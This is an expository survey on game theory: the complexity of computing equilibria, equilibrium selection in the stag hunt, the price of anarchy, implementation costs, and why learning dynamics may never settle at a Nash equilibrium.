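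But the payoffs of an auction or a tax system are not independent draws, so a fairer test starts from a particular game and adds a little random noise to its payoffs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng did this for linear programs and proved that, even in the worst cases, a version of the simplex method then takes polynomial time on average, which largely explains why the method works well in practice. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm for two-player Nash equilibrium can take polynomial time on average under such noise, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomized algorithm. An equilibrium of the noisy game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, so an algorithm that was fast on noisy games would also be fast at finding equilibria to within inverse-polynomial error, a problem they had already shown to be PPAD-complete.

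Equilibria can also be hard to compute in games that were not invented to prove hardness. In Colonel Blotto, players divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever commits the most to a battlefield wins it. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) proves that computing an equilibrium to inverse-polynomial accuracy is PPAD-hard with five players. Together with the room-assignment and advertising results, this is evidence that hardness is not just an artefact of strange constructions, although the proofs still use worst-case numbers within each family of games. No theorem covers the distribution of games that a designer's search would visit, so the designer has to measure a solver's speed and accuracy on those games.

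Small changes to the rules can also decide whether an equilibrium is easy to compute. The Blotto result holds when tied players split the prize, but the prospects for computing an equilibrium improve if every tied player receives the full prize. In the room-assignment scheme, an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time when each student uses only two ratings, but the problem is PPAD-hard with three. In advertising auctions, finding any pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete if winners pay the second-highest bid, whereas if they pay their own bids, the equilibrium factors are unique and a convex program finds them in polynomial time, as Shimizu notes. A designer who is free to choose between such rules can pick the one whose outcome can be predicted.

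## Why a game can have several equilibria, and what it costs to be left with one

A designer who could compute every equilibrium of a game would still need to know which one the players will reach. Games tend to have several equilibria when an action becomes more rewarding as more of the other players take it. In a stag hunt, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does it too, and a new payment system is useful only if shops accept it. The number of equilibria can grow quickly with the number of actions. If two friends each go to one of ten cafés and get a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise, the game has 1,023 equilibria, one for each non-empty set of cafés from which both friends pick with equal probability.

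### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's mathematical structure. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, reviews its two main criteria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. Risk dominance compares equilibria by what each player would lose by being the only one to leave. In a game with two players, two actions each and two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses risk-dominates the other.

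In the stag hunt the criteria disagree. Stag payoff-dominates Hare, because each hunter earns 1 instead of 0.75. But a hunter who abandons the Stag equilibrium alone loses 0.25, while one who abandons the Hare equilibrium alone loses 0.75. The products are

$$\text{Stag: } 0.25\times 0.25=0.0625,\qquad \text{Hare: } 0.75\times 0.75=0.5625,$$

so Hare risk-dominates Stag. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against an opponent who tosses a coin, which is the comparison Skyrms made. A finer measure is the size of Stag's basin of attraction, the highest probability of Hare at which a hunter would still be willing to play Stag. Here it is 0.25, and Stag would be risk-dominant if it were above 0.5.

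Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from four axioms, one of which is that only the players' best responses matter. Payoff dominance violates this axiom. Suppose the village gives each hunter 1 whenever the other hunter plays Hare. Neither hunter's best response changes, since neither controls the gift he receives, but the Hare equilibrium now gives each hunter 1.75 and payoff-dominates Stag.

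Harsanyi and Selten still ranked payoff dominance first, arguing that rational players can trust each other to pick the equilibrium that is better for all. Van Damme doesn't find their arguments fully convincing. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that letting the hunters talk first may not help. In his version of the game, a hunter who goes after hares does better if the other goes for the stag, so every hunter will promise to play Stag whatever he intends to do, and the promise conveys no information. This objection is weaker in the stag hunt used here, where a hare is worth 0.75 whatever the other hunter does, so nobody gains by lying.

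Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, compare several selection theories, including their own, which starts from slight uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose a hare is worth $x$ and each hunter observes $x$ with a small error. A hunter who sees a value well above 1 will certainly play Hare. One who sees a value just below 1 knows the other may have seen a value above 1, and so plays Hare too. The argument repeats for lower and lower values. The same reasoning works upwards from 0 for Stag. The two arguments meet at $x=0.5$, where a hunter thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. At $x=0.75$ the hunters therefore play Hare, as risk dominance predicts.

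This agreement does not extend to larger games. If three hunters must all cooperate to catch the stag, the argument from uncertain payoffs selects Stag when $x$ is below 1/3, whereas Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance selects it up to about 0.38. With more than two equilibria, risk dominance can even form a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A.

### Which equilibrium players reach

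*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) study players who usually choose a best response to past play but occasionally make mistakes. In a group of 100 hunters, suppose each plays against all the others and chooses the best response to what they did in the previous period. Without mistakes, hunters who all play Stag or all play Hare will do so forever. It takes 25 simultaneous mistakes to move the group from Stag to Hare, but 76 to move it back. If each hunter errs with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the chances of these shifts shrink roughly like $\varepsilon^{25}$ and $\varepsilon^{76}$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the group spends almost all its time at Hare. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that, in large populations, players spend almost all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium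 in every symmetric two-action game of this kind.

In practice, play may never reach the long-run outcome. With an error rate of 5%, 25 or more of the 100 hunters err in the same period about once in 55 billion periods. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concludes that in large populations where anyone can meet anyone, history largely determines play. Play can change faster when contact is local. If the hunters stand in a ring and each deals only with his two neighbors, two adjacent mistakes are enough to spread Hare, because the hunters next to the pair now each face one Hare and one Stag, prefer Hare, and pass the change on.

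The result also depends on mistakes being about equally likely in every state of play. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that if error rates can vary with the state, some choice of rates will produce any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes. Suppose the hunters err with probability $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ when most of them play Stag and $\varepsilon$ otherwise. With 100 hunters, the long-run prediction is Stag if $\alpha$ is above 76/25, or about 3. Bergin and Lipman think a lower error rate at Stag is reasonable, since players who earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. A fixed ratio between the two rates, such as one to ten, would not change the prediction.

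Laboratory experiments support neither criterion by itself. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants, who could not communicate and changed partners between rounds. Three of these experiments included a game equivalent to the stag hunt here, up to the scale of the payoffs. In that game, 60% of people chose Stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth, but the eighth-round share ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others.

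Dal Bó and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people played 16 stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds. The size of Stag's basin predicted choices better than either criterion. By the last round, 9% chose Stag in the game with the smallest basin (0.09), against 97% in the game with the largest (0.77). But in one game where Stag was risk-dominant, with a basin of 0.57, the share choosing Stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Presentation also affected choices. In a game with a basin of 0.38, 20% chose Stag in the last round when it was one of the 16, but Stag became common when people played only that game, so a rule based on payoffs alone cannot predict both results.

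Even when the criteria agree, they can still predict poorly. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes an experiment in which one equilibrium was dominant by both criteria, but only half the participants chose the corresponding action. For learning programs, the starting point affects which equilibrium they reach. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the stag hunt in which learners reach the better equilibrium from only one of four starting points.

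### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Even if nobody can predict which equilibrium the players will reach, a designer can calculate how far their total payoff could fall short of the maximum. The price of anarchy is the highest total payoff the players could achieve under any strategies, divided by their total payoff in the worst equilibrium. The price of stability divides the same highest total by the total in the best equilibrium. In the stag hunt the highest total is 2, and the Hare and mixed equilibria both yield 1.5, so the price of anarchy is $2/1.5\approx1.33$. The price of stability is 1, because the hunters can achieve the highest total in equilibrium.

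The price of anarchy can be much larger than the price of stability. Suppose $n$ commuters choose between two shuttle buses, one costing 1 to run and the other costing $n$, and the passengers on each bus split its cost equally. If everyone takes the expensive bus, each pays 1. A commuter who switches to the cheap bus alone also pays 1, so nobody gains by switching. The group spends $n$ when it could have spent 1, so the price of anarchy, which for costs is the worst equilibrium's cost divided by the lowest possible cost, is $n$. The price of stability is 1, because everyone taking the cheap bus is also an equilibrium.

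A low price of anarchy is reassuring because it holds whichever equilibrium the players reach. Zhang and colleagues note that, for some classes of games, Tim Roughgarden's "smoothness" method extends such guarantees to the average payoffs of no-regret learners. In the stag hunt, the extension follows directly because each hunter can secure 0.75 by always choosing Hare, so every coarse correlated equilibrium gives the two hunters at least 1.5 in total. The price of stability matters when a designer can propose an equilibrium and expect the players to follow it. It can be difficult to calculate, since Yannakakis notes that finding the best equilibrium is often NP-hard, even in games that always have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

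### Partial and full implementation

A designer partially implements an outcome by making it the outcome of at least one equilibrium, and fully implements it by making it the outcome of every equilibrium. The village has partial implementation without changing the game, because both hunters playing Stag is already an equilibrium. Full implementation requires removing the other equilibria.

Sometimes this is impossible. Suppose the designer doesn't know the players' preferences and has a rule $f$ that lists the acceptable outcomes for each set of preferences $R$ the players might have. Eric Maskin showed, in a paper that circulated in 1977 and appeared in 1999, that a designer can fully implement $f$ in Nash equilibrium only if it is monotonic. Let $a$ be acceptable under $R$, and let the preferences change to $R'$ in such a way that no outcome overtakes $a$ in any player's ranking. Then $a$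 must still be acceptable:

$$a\in f(R)\ \text{ and }\ \{b: a\succsim_i b\}\subseteq\{b: a\succsim_i' b\}\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a\in f(R').$$

Here $a\succsim_i b$ means that player $i$ likes $a$ at least as much as $b$ under $R$, and $\succsim_i'$ means the same under $R'$. To prove the result, suppose some equilibrium produces $a$ under $R$. Then no player can reach anything they like better than $a$ by deviating. This is still true under $R'$, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium and produce $a$.

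King Solomon's problem fails the monotonicity test. Anna and Beth both claim a child, and both know who the mother is, but the king does not. He can give the child to Anna, give it to Beth, or cut it in two. The true mother would rather lose the child than see it killed, and the impostor has the opposite preference. If Anna is the mother, the right outcome is to give her the child. If Beth is the mother instead, giving the child to Anna is still Anna's first choice. It was Beth's last choice when Anna was the mother, so it cannot have dropped in Beth's ranking. Monotonicity therefore requires that giving Anna the child still be acceptable, even though she is now the impostor. Any procedure with an equilibrium that gives Anna the child when she is the mother also has one that gives it to her when she is not.

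Maskin showed that with three or more players, monotonicity is enough if the rule also accepts any outcome that all players but one rank first. In the usual proof, each player announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number, and if the announcements conflict badly enough, whoever named the highest number gets their way. Such a conflict can't be an equilibrium, because someone would always want to name a higher number. Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 that devices like this eliminate bad equilibria only by leaving players without a best response, and it is hard to say what real players would do then.

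### What it costs to remove the Hare equilibrium

The village knows the hunters' payoffs and can pay the hunters to play Stag, so it needs to work out how much that would cost. If it pays $\theta$ to each hunter who plays Stag, whatever the other does, then a hunter whose partner plays Hare earns $\theta$ from Stag and 0.75 from Hare. Both playing Hare therefore remains an equilibrium unless $\theta$ exceeds 0.75. Above that, Stag is dominant for both hunters, and the village pays just over 1.5 in total to raise the catch by 0.5.

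Subsidizing only one hunter halves the cost. If Anna gets slightly more than 0.75 for playing Stag, it becomes her dominant action. Beth can work this out, and since she earns 1 from Stag and 0.75 from Hare when Anna plays Stag, she plays Stag without a subsidy. This takes slightly more reasoning than the equal subsidy, because Beth has to trust that Anna will follow her own interest. At just over 0.75, the subsidy still costs the village more than the extra catch is worth. If the village can observe each hunter's choice, it could do better by promising to compensate Anna if she hunts the stag alone, which costs nothing if both play Stag.

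Employers often can't offer this kind of insurance, because they see whether a project succeeded but not who worked on it. In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2024) lectures on a 2004 result about such a team. In one example there are three agents, and working costs each of them almost exactly 1. An agent who works completes their task for certain, and one who shirks completes it half the time. The project succeeds only if all three tasks are completed, and each agent receives a reward if it succeeds.

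The project succeeds with probability 1/8 if no agent works, 1/4 if one does, 1/2 if two do and 1 if all three do. If the other two are working, an agent's effort adds 1/2 to the chance of success, so a reward of 2 for success covers the agent's effort cost of 1. But if everyone is offered 2, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone shirks, because an agent working alone would add only 1/8. To eliminate that equilibrium, the employer can offer one agent 8, which is enough to make work worthwhile even if the others shirk. The second agent can then count on the first to work, so its own effort adds at least 1/4 and a reward of 4 is enough. The third can count on both and needs 2.

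| Employer's aim | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working is one equilibrium | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Working is the only equilibrium | 8, 4, 2 | 14 |
| The same, with equal public rewards | 8, 8, 8 | 24 |

To make working the only equilibrium, the employer has to pay slightly more than these amounts. The cheapest way to guarantee effort is therefore to pay one agent four times as much as another who is practically identical. Winter also shows that paying each agent 2 would be enough if the agents could agree to change their behaviour together, since all three would gain by switching from shirking to working.

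Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) found in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* that an employer who keeps offers secret has no reason to pay identical agents unequally. The employer makes each offer privately and tells the agents only how likely they are to hold each place in the ranking. In Winter's example, an agent who considers all three places equally likely expects their effort to add $(1/8+1/4+1/2)/3=7/24$ to the chance of success, so a reward of $24/7$, about 3.43, covers the cost of working. The three rewards total about 10.3, which is less than the 14 needed with public offers but still well above 6. The employer therefore pays a premium to exclude the bad equilibrium even with secret contracts.

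### How equilibria appear and vanish

In the earlier village example, where both hunters receive a subsidy $\theta$, each hunter plays Stag with probability $q=0.75-\theta$ in the mixed equilibrium. This probability reaches zero at $\theta=0.75$, where the mixed equilibrium merges with the Hare equilibrium. Above 0.75, neither exists. A tax on Stag instead moves the mixed equilibrium toward the Stag equilibrium. The two merge when the tax reaches 0.25 and disappear above it.

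Plotting $q$ against $\theta$ gives an unbroken S-shaped curve. It follows the Hare equilibrium up to $\theta = 0.75$, folds back along the mixed equilibrium to $\theta = -0.25$, and folds again onto the Stag equilibrium. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proved in 1986 that the equilibria of all games of a given size fit together in this way. Van Damme compares the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria to a rubber sheet laid over the set of games, with folds but no holes or gaps.

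Folds matter to a designer because play has to jump at them. If the hunters start at Hare and the village gradually raises the subsidy, they stay at Hare until the subsidy reaches 0.75, then switch to Stag, and the catch rises from 1.5 to 2. Lowering the subsidy again doesn't return them to Hare, because Stag remains an equilibrium all the way down.

Harsanyi proved in 1973 that for almost every choice of payoffs, a game has an odd number of equilibria, each of which moves continuously when the payoffs change slightly. The stag hunt is an exception at exactly $\theta=0.75$, where it has two. A randomly chosen game will almost never be at such a fold, but a designer who varies the rules continuously can easily cross one.

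### Optimistic, pessimistic and smooth predictions

To compare two settings of the rules, a designer needs a single prediction for each. The optimistic and pessimistic readings use the best and the worst equilibrium. A third approach assumes that players respond smoothly to payoffs instead of switching abruptly from one action to another. In the logit version, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced for games in 1995, a hunter plays Stag with probability

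$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q+\theta-0.75)/\tau}},$$

where $q+\theta-0.75$ is Stag's advantage over Hare and $\tau$ is the amount of noise in the hunter's choice. In this game the equation has a single solution for every $\theta$ if $\tau$ is above 0.25. The table gives the expected value of the catch under each rule, with $\tau=0.3$ for the smooth one.

| Subsidy per hunter | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Smooth |
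|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.37 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.91 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.92 |

An optimistic village would pay nothing, since it assumes that the hunters already coordinate on Stag. The laboratory results suggest that this is risky. The optimistic rule makes sense only if something outside the payoffs, such as a trusted recommendation, leads the players to the good equilibrium.

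Designing for the worst equilibrium is safe but can be expensive. In Winter's example, it more than doubles the wage bill. The design problem may also have no exact solution. Every subsidy above 0.75 eliminates the Hare equilibrium but 0.75 itself does not, so there is no smallest subsidy that works. The worst equilibrium may also be one that players are unlikely to reach. Small subsidies look harmful in the table because of the mixed equilibrium, which most learning processes move away from. But they also enlarge Stag's basin, from 0.25 to 0.5 at $\theta=0.25$, and in the experiments of Dal Bó and colleagues people chose Stag more often when its basin was larger. Designers who train rules against worst-case responses face the same problems.

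The smooth rule has no jumps, so a computer can calculate how the prediction changes with $\theta$. But a search that follows this slope in small steps can still start in the wrong direction. Starting from no subsidy, a small increase lowers the predicted catch because more hunters go after the stag alone, so the search would begin by taxing Stag. The result also depends on $\tau$, which the designer has to choose or estimate. With less noise, the equation can have several solutions again, and with $\tau=0.3$ it predicts that only 10% of unsubsidized hunters play Stag, far below the 56% that Dal Bó and colleagues report for the equivalent laboratory game.

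Harsanyi and Selten's method, the tracing procedure, is smooth in a different sense. It starts with each player's best response to a rough guess about the others' strategies and gradually replaces the guess with their actual strategies until it reaches an equilibrium. A version with a small penalty on extreme probabilities always gives a single answer, but in the stag hunt that answer still switches from Hare to Stag as the subsidy passes 0.25, where Stag becomes risk-dominant. Maximum-entropy selection, which picks the most random equilibrium in a given set, avoids such switches under some conditions, but it is also an assumption about the players that the designer has to test.

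## Why learning agents may never settle at an equilibrium

An equilibrium predicts the behaviour of learners only if learning leads to it, which can happen in more than one sense. Play converges if each player's strategy approaches a fixed strategy over time. Time averages converge if the average of each player's past strategies approaches a fixed limit, even if the strategies keep changing. An equilibrium is stable under a learning dynamic if players who start close to it stay close and eventually return to it. In the stag hunt, the equilibria where both hunters play Stag and where both play Hare are stable under most dynamics. The mixed equilibrium is not, because if one hunter plays Stag with probability slightly above 0.75, the other shifts toward Stag, which makes the first shift further toward Stag.

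Regret guarantees concern only averages over time. In *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games*, Wang, Acharya and colleagues call it a central question whether natural learning rules can also bring play itself to a Nash equilibrium.

### Matching pennies, round by round

Anna and Beth each choose Heads or Tails. Anna earns 1 if the choices match, Beth earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns nothing. In the only equilibrium, each chooses Heads with probability 0.5.

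Suppose both players learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule that has no regret in the long run if its step size $\eta$ shrinks suitably over time. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is that action's expected payoff against the other player's current strategy, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Let $x$ and $y$ be Anna's and Beth's probabilities of Heads. Heads earns Anna $y$ and Tails earns her $1-y$, so she multiplies her odds of Heads, $x/(1-x)$, by $e^{\eta(2y-1)}$. Beth multiplies hers by $e^{\eta(1-2x)}$.

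Play starts at $x=0.6$ and $y=0.5$, with $\eta=1$. Anna's two actions earn the same against Beth, so Anna doesn't change her strategy. Heads earns Beth 0.4 and Tails earns her 0.6, so her odds of Heads fall from 1 to $e^{-0.2}\approx0.82$, which is a probability of 0.45. The table continues the calculation.

| Round | Anna's chance of Heads | Beth's chance of Heads | Anna's average so far | Beth's average so far |
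|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

In about one lap around the equilibrium, Anna's chance of Heads has gone from 0.60 to 0.84. To see why the spiral widens, write $X$ and $Y$ for the logarithms of the two players' odds, which are both zero at the equilibrium. Close to it, $2x-1\approx X/2$ and $2y-1\approx Y/2$, so one round takes $(X,Y)$ to $(X+\eta Y/2,\;Y-\eta X/2)$. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

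$$\Big(X+\tfrac{\eta}{2}Y\Big)^2+\Big(Y-\tfrac{\eta}{2}X\Big)^2=\Big(1+\tfrac{\eta^2}{4}\Big)\big(X^2+Y^2\big).$$

With $\eta=1$ the distance grows by about 12% a round. Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the rule becomes the replicator dynamic, which biologists use to model evolution, and play follows a closed loop around the equilibrium.

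The averages behave much better. Beth's log-odds fall by $\eta(2x-1)$ in each round, so adding up $T$ rounds gives Anna's average chance of Heads:

$$\bar x=\frac12+\frac{Y_0-Y_T}{2\eta T}.$$

The log-odds grow only about as fast as $\sqrt T$, so the average approaches 0.5. After 1,000 rounds both averages are within 0.03 of 0.5, but by then each player chooses the same side almost every time for dozens of rounds in a row.

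In this example, a small change to the rule makes the spiral turn inward. Each player forecasts the next round's payoffs by doubling the latest ones and subtracting those from the round before, which corrects in advance for the other player's movement. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists several such "optimistic" methods that provably converge in zero-sum games. It also cites results showing that, in almost all games, no member of a broad family of standard no-regret rules is stable at an equilibrium where some player randomizes.

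### Cycles and chaos

In some games even the averages never settle. Lloyd Shapley published the classic example in 1964. In an equivalent version, Anna and Beth each pick one of three cafés on a ring road. Anna earns 1 if they pick the same café, and Beth earns 1 if she picks the next one clockwise from Anna's. In the only equilibrium, each picks all three cafés equally often and earns 1/3 on average.

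Suppose each player instead picks the best response to how often the other has chosen each café so far, a rule known as fictitious play. If they start at the same café, Beth moves on, Anna eventually follows, Beth moves on again, and so on around the ring. Old rounds count as much as new ones, so each move takes longer than the last. The time spent at each café grows by a roughly constant factor, which is enough to keep the averages swinging forever. One player or the other earns 1 in every round, whereas their total payoff in equilibrium averages 2/3. A designer who evaluated the game at its equilibrium would therefore underestimate the total by a third.

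Learners may not even cycle regularly. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by the replicator dynamic. They changed the payoffs so that a tie transfers a small payoff from one player to the other, which keeps the game zero-sum. Play follows a regular pattern around the equilibrium without this change, but with it some starting points lead to chaos, in which play from two almost identical starts diverges exponentially fast. A small error in measuring the starting strategies then makes it impossible to predict play many rounds later.

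Learning agents may never settle at an equilibrium even if they have low regret. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that play can be chaotic even when its average approaches the set of correlated equilibria at the fastest possible rate.

### What uncoupled players cannot do

These failures might only show that researchers have picked poor learning rules. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that the problem goes deeper. Their theorem concerns rules with the following properties:

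- The rate at which a player changes strategy depends on that player's own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on anyone else's payoffs. In symbols, $\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i)$. This is what "uncoupled" means.
- The rate depends on nothing else, so the players use no chance in their updates and no memory beyond what the current strategies record.
- The rate varies smoothly with the strategies.
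- Every game in question has exactly one equilibrium, so the players have no selection problem.
- Play converges to that equilibrium from every starting point, and small disturbances near it die out exponentially.

No rule has all these properties, even if we consider only games arbitrarily close to one particular game. The theorem does not require players to act sensibly, so it covers even rules under which they make themselves worse off.

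One of the two proofs uses a three-player game from James Jordan. Each player has two actions. Anna earns 1 for choosing a different action from Beth, Beth for differing from Carl, and Carl for differing from Anna. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 0.5.

If Carl's payoff for one of the two ways of differing from Anna changes slightly, Anna's equilibrium probability moves, say to 0.51, because her probabilities have to keep Carl indifferent. Beth and Carl stay at 0.5. A convergent rule must leave all three players' probabilities unchanged at the new equilibrium, so Anna doesn't move when she is at 0.51 and the others are at 0.5. Since her own payoffs are the same in both games, an uncoupled rule doesn't move her at that point in the original game either. The rule therefore doesn't push her back toward 0.5 when she alone drifts away from it. The same argument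 applies to Beth and Carl.

In symbols, $\partial F_i/\partial x_i=0$ at the equilibrium for each player. These three numbers are the diagonal of the matrix of derivatives that governs play near the equilibrium, so the matrix's eigenvalues sum to zero. Small disturbances die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which would make the sum negative, so no such rule exists.

Each premise is needed. If the players know one another's payoffs, they can all compute the equilibrium and play it immediately. If they aim only for the set of correlated equilibria, the uncoupled switching rule from Hart and Mas-Colell's earlier work can bring their average play to that set. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that there must be coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

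Chance and memory can also help players reach an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be certain to reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, if the game has one. Under one such rule, a player repeats an action if no player changed action between those two rounds and the action is a best response to the others. Otherwise the player picks at random. This is closer to blind search than to learning. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, the players have to hit on that equilibrium twice in a row by luck, which takes about a million rounds on average.

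### Rules that may use everyone's payoffs

Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that rules be uncoupled. They allowed a rule to use every player's payoffs, as long as the players' next strategies depend continuously on their current ones, without randomness or memory.

Milionis and colleagues define convergence by chain recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps, like those caused by a computer's rounding errors. Every equilibrium where play stays put is chain recurrent, and so is every point on a cycle. Charles Conley proved that play always approaches the set of chain recurrent points. They therefore count a learning rule as convergent for a game only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the game's Nash equilibria.

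No rule meets this definition for a certain game with two players and three actions each, a variant of rock-paper-scissors from Kohlberg and Mertens. The game is degenerate, meaning it has the kind of ties that the Lemke–Howson algorithm has to exclude. Its equilibria form a closed six-sided loop, rather than separate points, in the four-dimensional space of strategies. Roughly speaking, a rule that drew all play onto the loop while leaving the equilibria in place would continuously squash the solid strategy space onto a loop with a hole in it. This is topologically impossible, for the same reason that nobody can press a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it.

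The definition excludes even some rules that always lead players to a Nash equilibrium. For example, a rule that sends players from every starting point to one chosen equilibrium on the loop does not meet it, because players who start at any other equilibrium have to leave that equilibrium.

Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for $\varepsilon$-equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it holds for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09 and covers a set of games with positive measure, so randomly chosen payoffs have some chance of producing such a game. Designers still have options, because almost all of these games are non-degenerate, and Milionis and colleagues show that every non-degenerate game has a rule that converges to its exact equilibria. The approximate version can therefore exclude only rules that settle on the whole set of approximate equilibria, not rules that end at some point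 in it.

For non-degenerate games, the obstacle seems to be computation. In the journal version, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) conjectured that the impossibility result also holds for these games under assumptions about computational complexity. Two families of convergent rules illustrate this obstacle.

The simplest rule moves from every strategy straight toward one equilibrium, so a single step determines a line that contains that equilibrium. A computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line. If it could also compute a step of this rule quickly, it could find an equilibrium quickly, and P would equal PPAD.

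A more elaborate rule keeps every equilibrium in place. It cuts the strategy space into slabs, moves play toward one equilibrium in each slab, and blends the directions near the walls so that the rule stays continuous. If the game has only one equilibrium, there is a single slab, and the rule points straight at the equilibrium from everywhere. If there are several, the blending ensures that the direction at a random point doesn't point straight at any of them. One step at a random point is therefore almost certainly enough to tell whether the game has one equilibrium or several. Deciding this is NP-hard, so a fast way to compute the step would imply NP = RP, meaning that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

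The Impossibility Conjecture, from February 2026, generalizes these results. Under this conjecture, if every game has a convergent rule whose steps each take polynomial time to compute, even if there are exponentially many steps, then P = PPAD. A partial result covers rules with an easily computed score that rises at every step until play reaches equilibrium. Such a rule would make PPAD equal to CLS, a class inside PPAD that most researchers believe is smaller.

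The conjecture is open. One natural approach to proving it can't work unless P = PPAD. The approach is to take a hypothetical convergent rule, query it at a manageable number of points and compute an equilibrium from the answers. It fails because some convergent rule is always consistent with answers that don't help find an equilibrium.

If the conjecture is true, real players or programs could not carry out any rule of this kind that converges in every game. A convergent rule exists for the non-degenerate games that a designer will usually encounter, but the players probably can't follow it. The 2022 theorem had suggested instead that topology prevented convergence, and that Nash equilibrium was incomplete as a prediction whatever the players did.

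Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, study an alternative to Nash equilibrium for predicting play. They use the attractors of the replicator dynamic, which are the sets of strategies that draw in nearby play. They draw an arrow from one joint action to another whenever one player alone can make that change and gain from it, then look for groups of joint actions that play can move around in but never leave. The stag hunt has two such groups, one for each equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, while in matching pennies all four joint actions form a single group. Earlier work had linked each attractor to at least one group, and researchers hoped that attractors and groups would match exactly. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that they don't, so this alternative to Nash equilibrium is still incomplete.

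### Games in which learning settles

The impossibility theorems concern rules that must work in every game, whereas a designer needs convergence only in one. The best-known class of games that favour convergence is potential games, in which a single function of the joint action rises whenever a player switches to an action that is better for that player. In the stag hunt, this function can be 0.25 when both hunters play Stag, 0.75 when both play Hare and 0 otherwise, since each change in it then equals the gain of the hunter who switches. If the hunters switch one at a time, and only when they gain, the function rises until neither can gain by switching, so play stops with both playing Stag or both playing Hare. Road traffic is also a potential game if the delay on each road depends only on the number of cars using it.

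Even here, convergence depends on how strongly the players react. Suppose many drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each road is the share of drivers using it, raised to the power $p$. If they split evenly, everyone's delay is $(1/2)^p$. If they overreact to yesterday's delays, they may all take one road one day and the other the next. Everyone's delay is then 1, which is $2^p$ times as long. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learning rules with large steps can produce both this oscillation and chaos. The usual convergence proofs avoid these outcomes by scaling the step size down by the worst possible congestion, which makes drivers less responsive as their number grows.

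A more surprising positive result covers games with no special structure. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery et al., 2026) considers all games without ties that have at least one pure equilibrium, weighting every way the players might rank the outcomes equally. Potential games are extremely rare in this set. But if the number of players is large compared with the number of actions, then in all but an exponentially small share of the set, a chain of best responses leads from any joint action that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium.

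In such a game, a very simple rule is certain to end at a pure equilibrium. In each round, every player switches to a best response with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats their last action. The rule is uncoupled and uses memory of only one round. Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that no rule this simple works in every game with a pure equilibrium, so this one must fail in some games. Their counterexample contains a cycle in which only one player can gain by switching at each point, and large random games almost never contain such a cycle.

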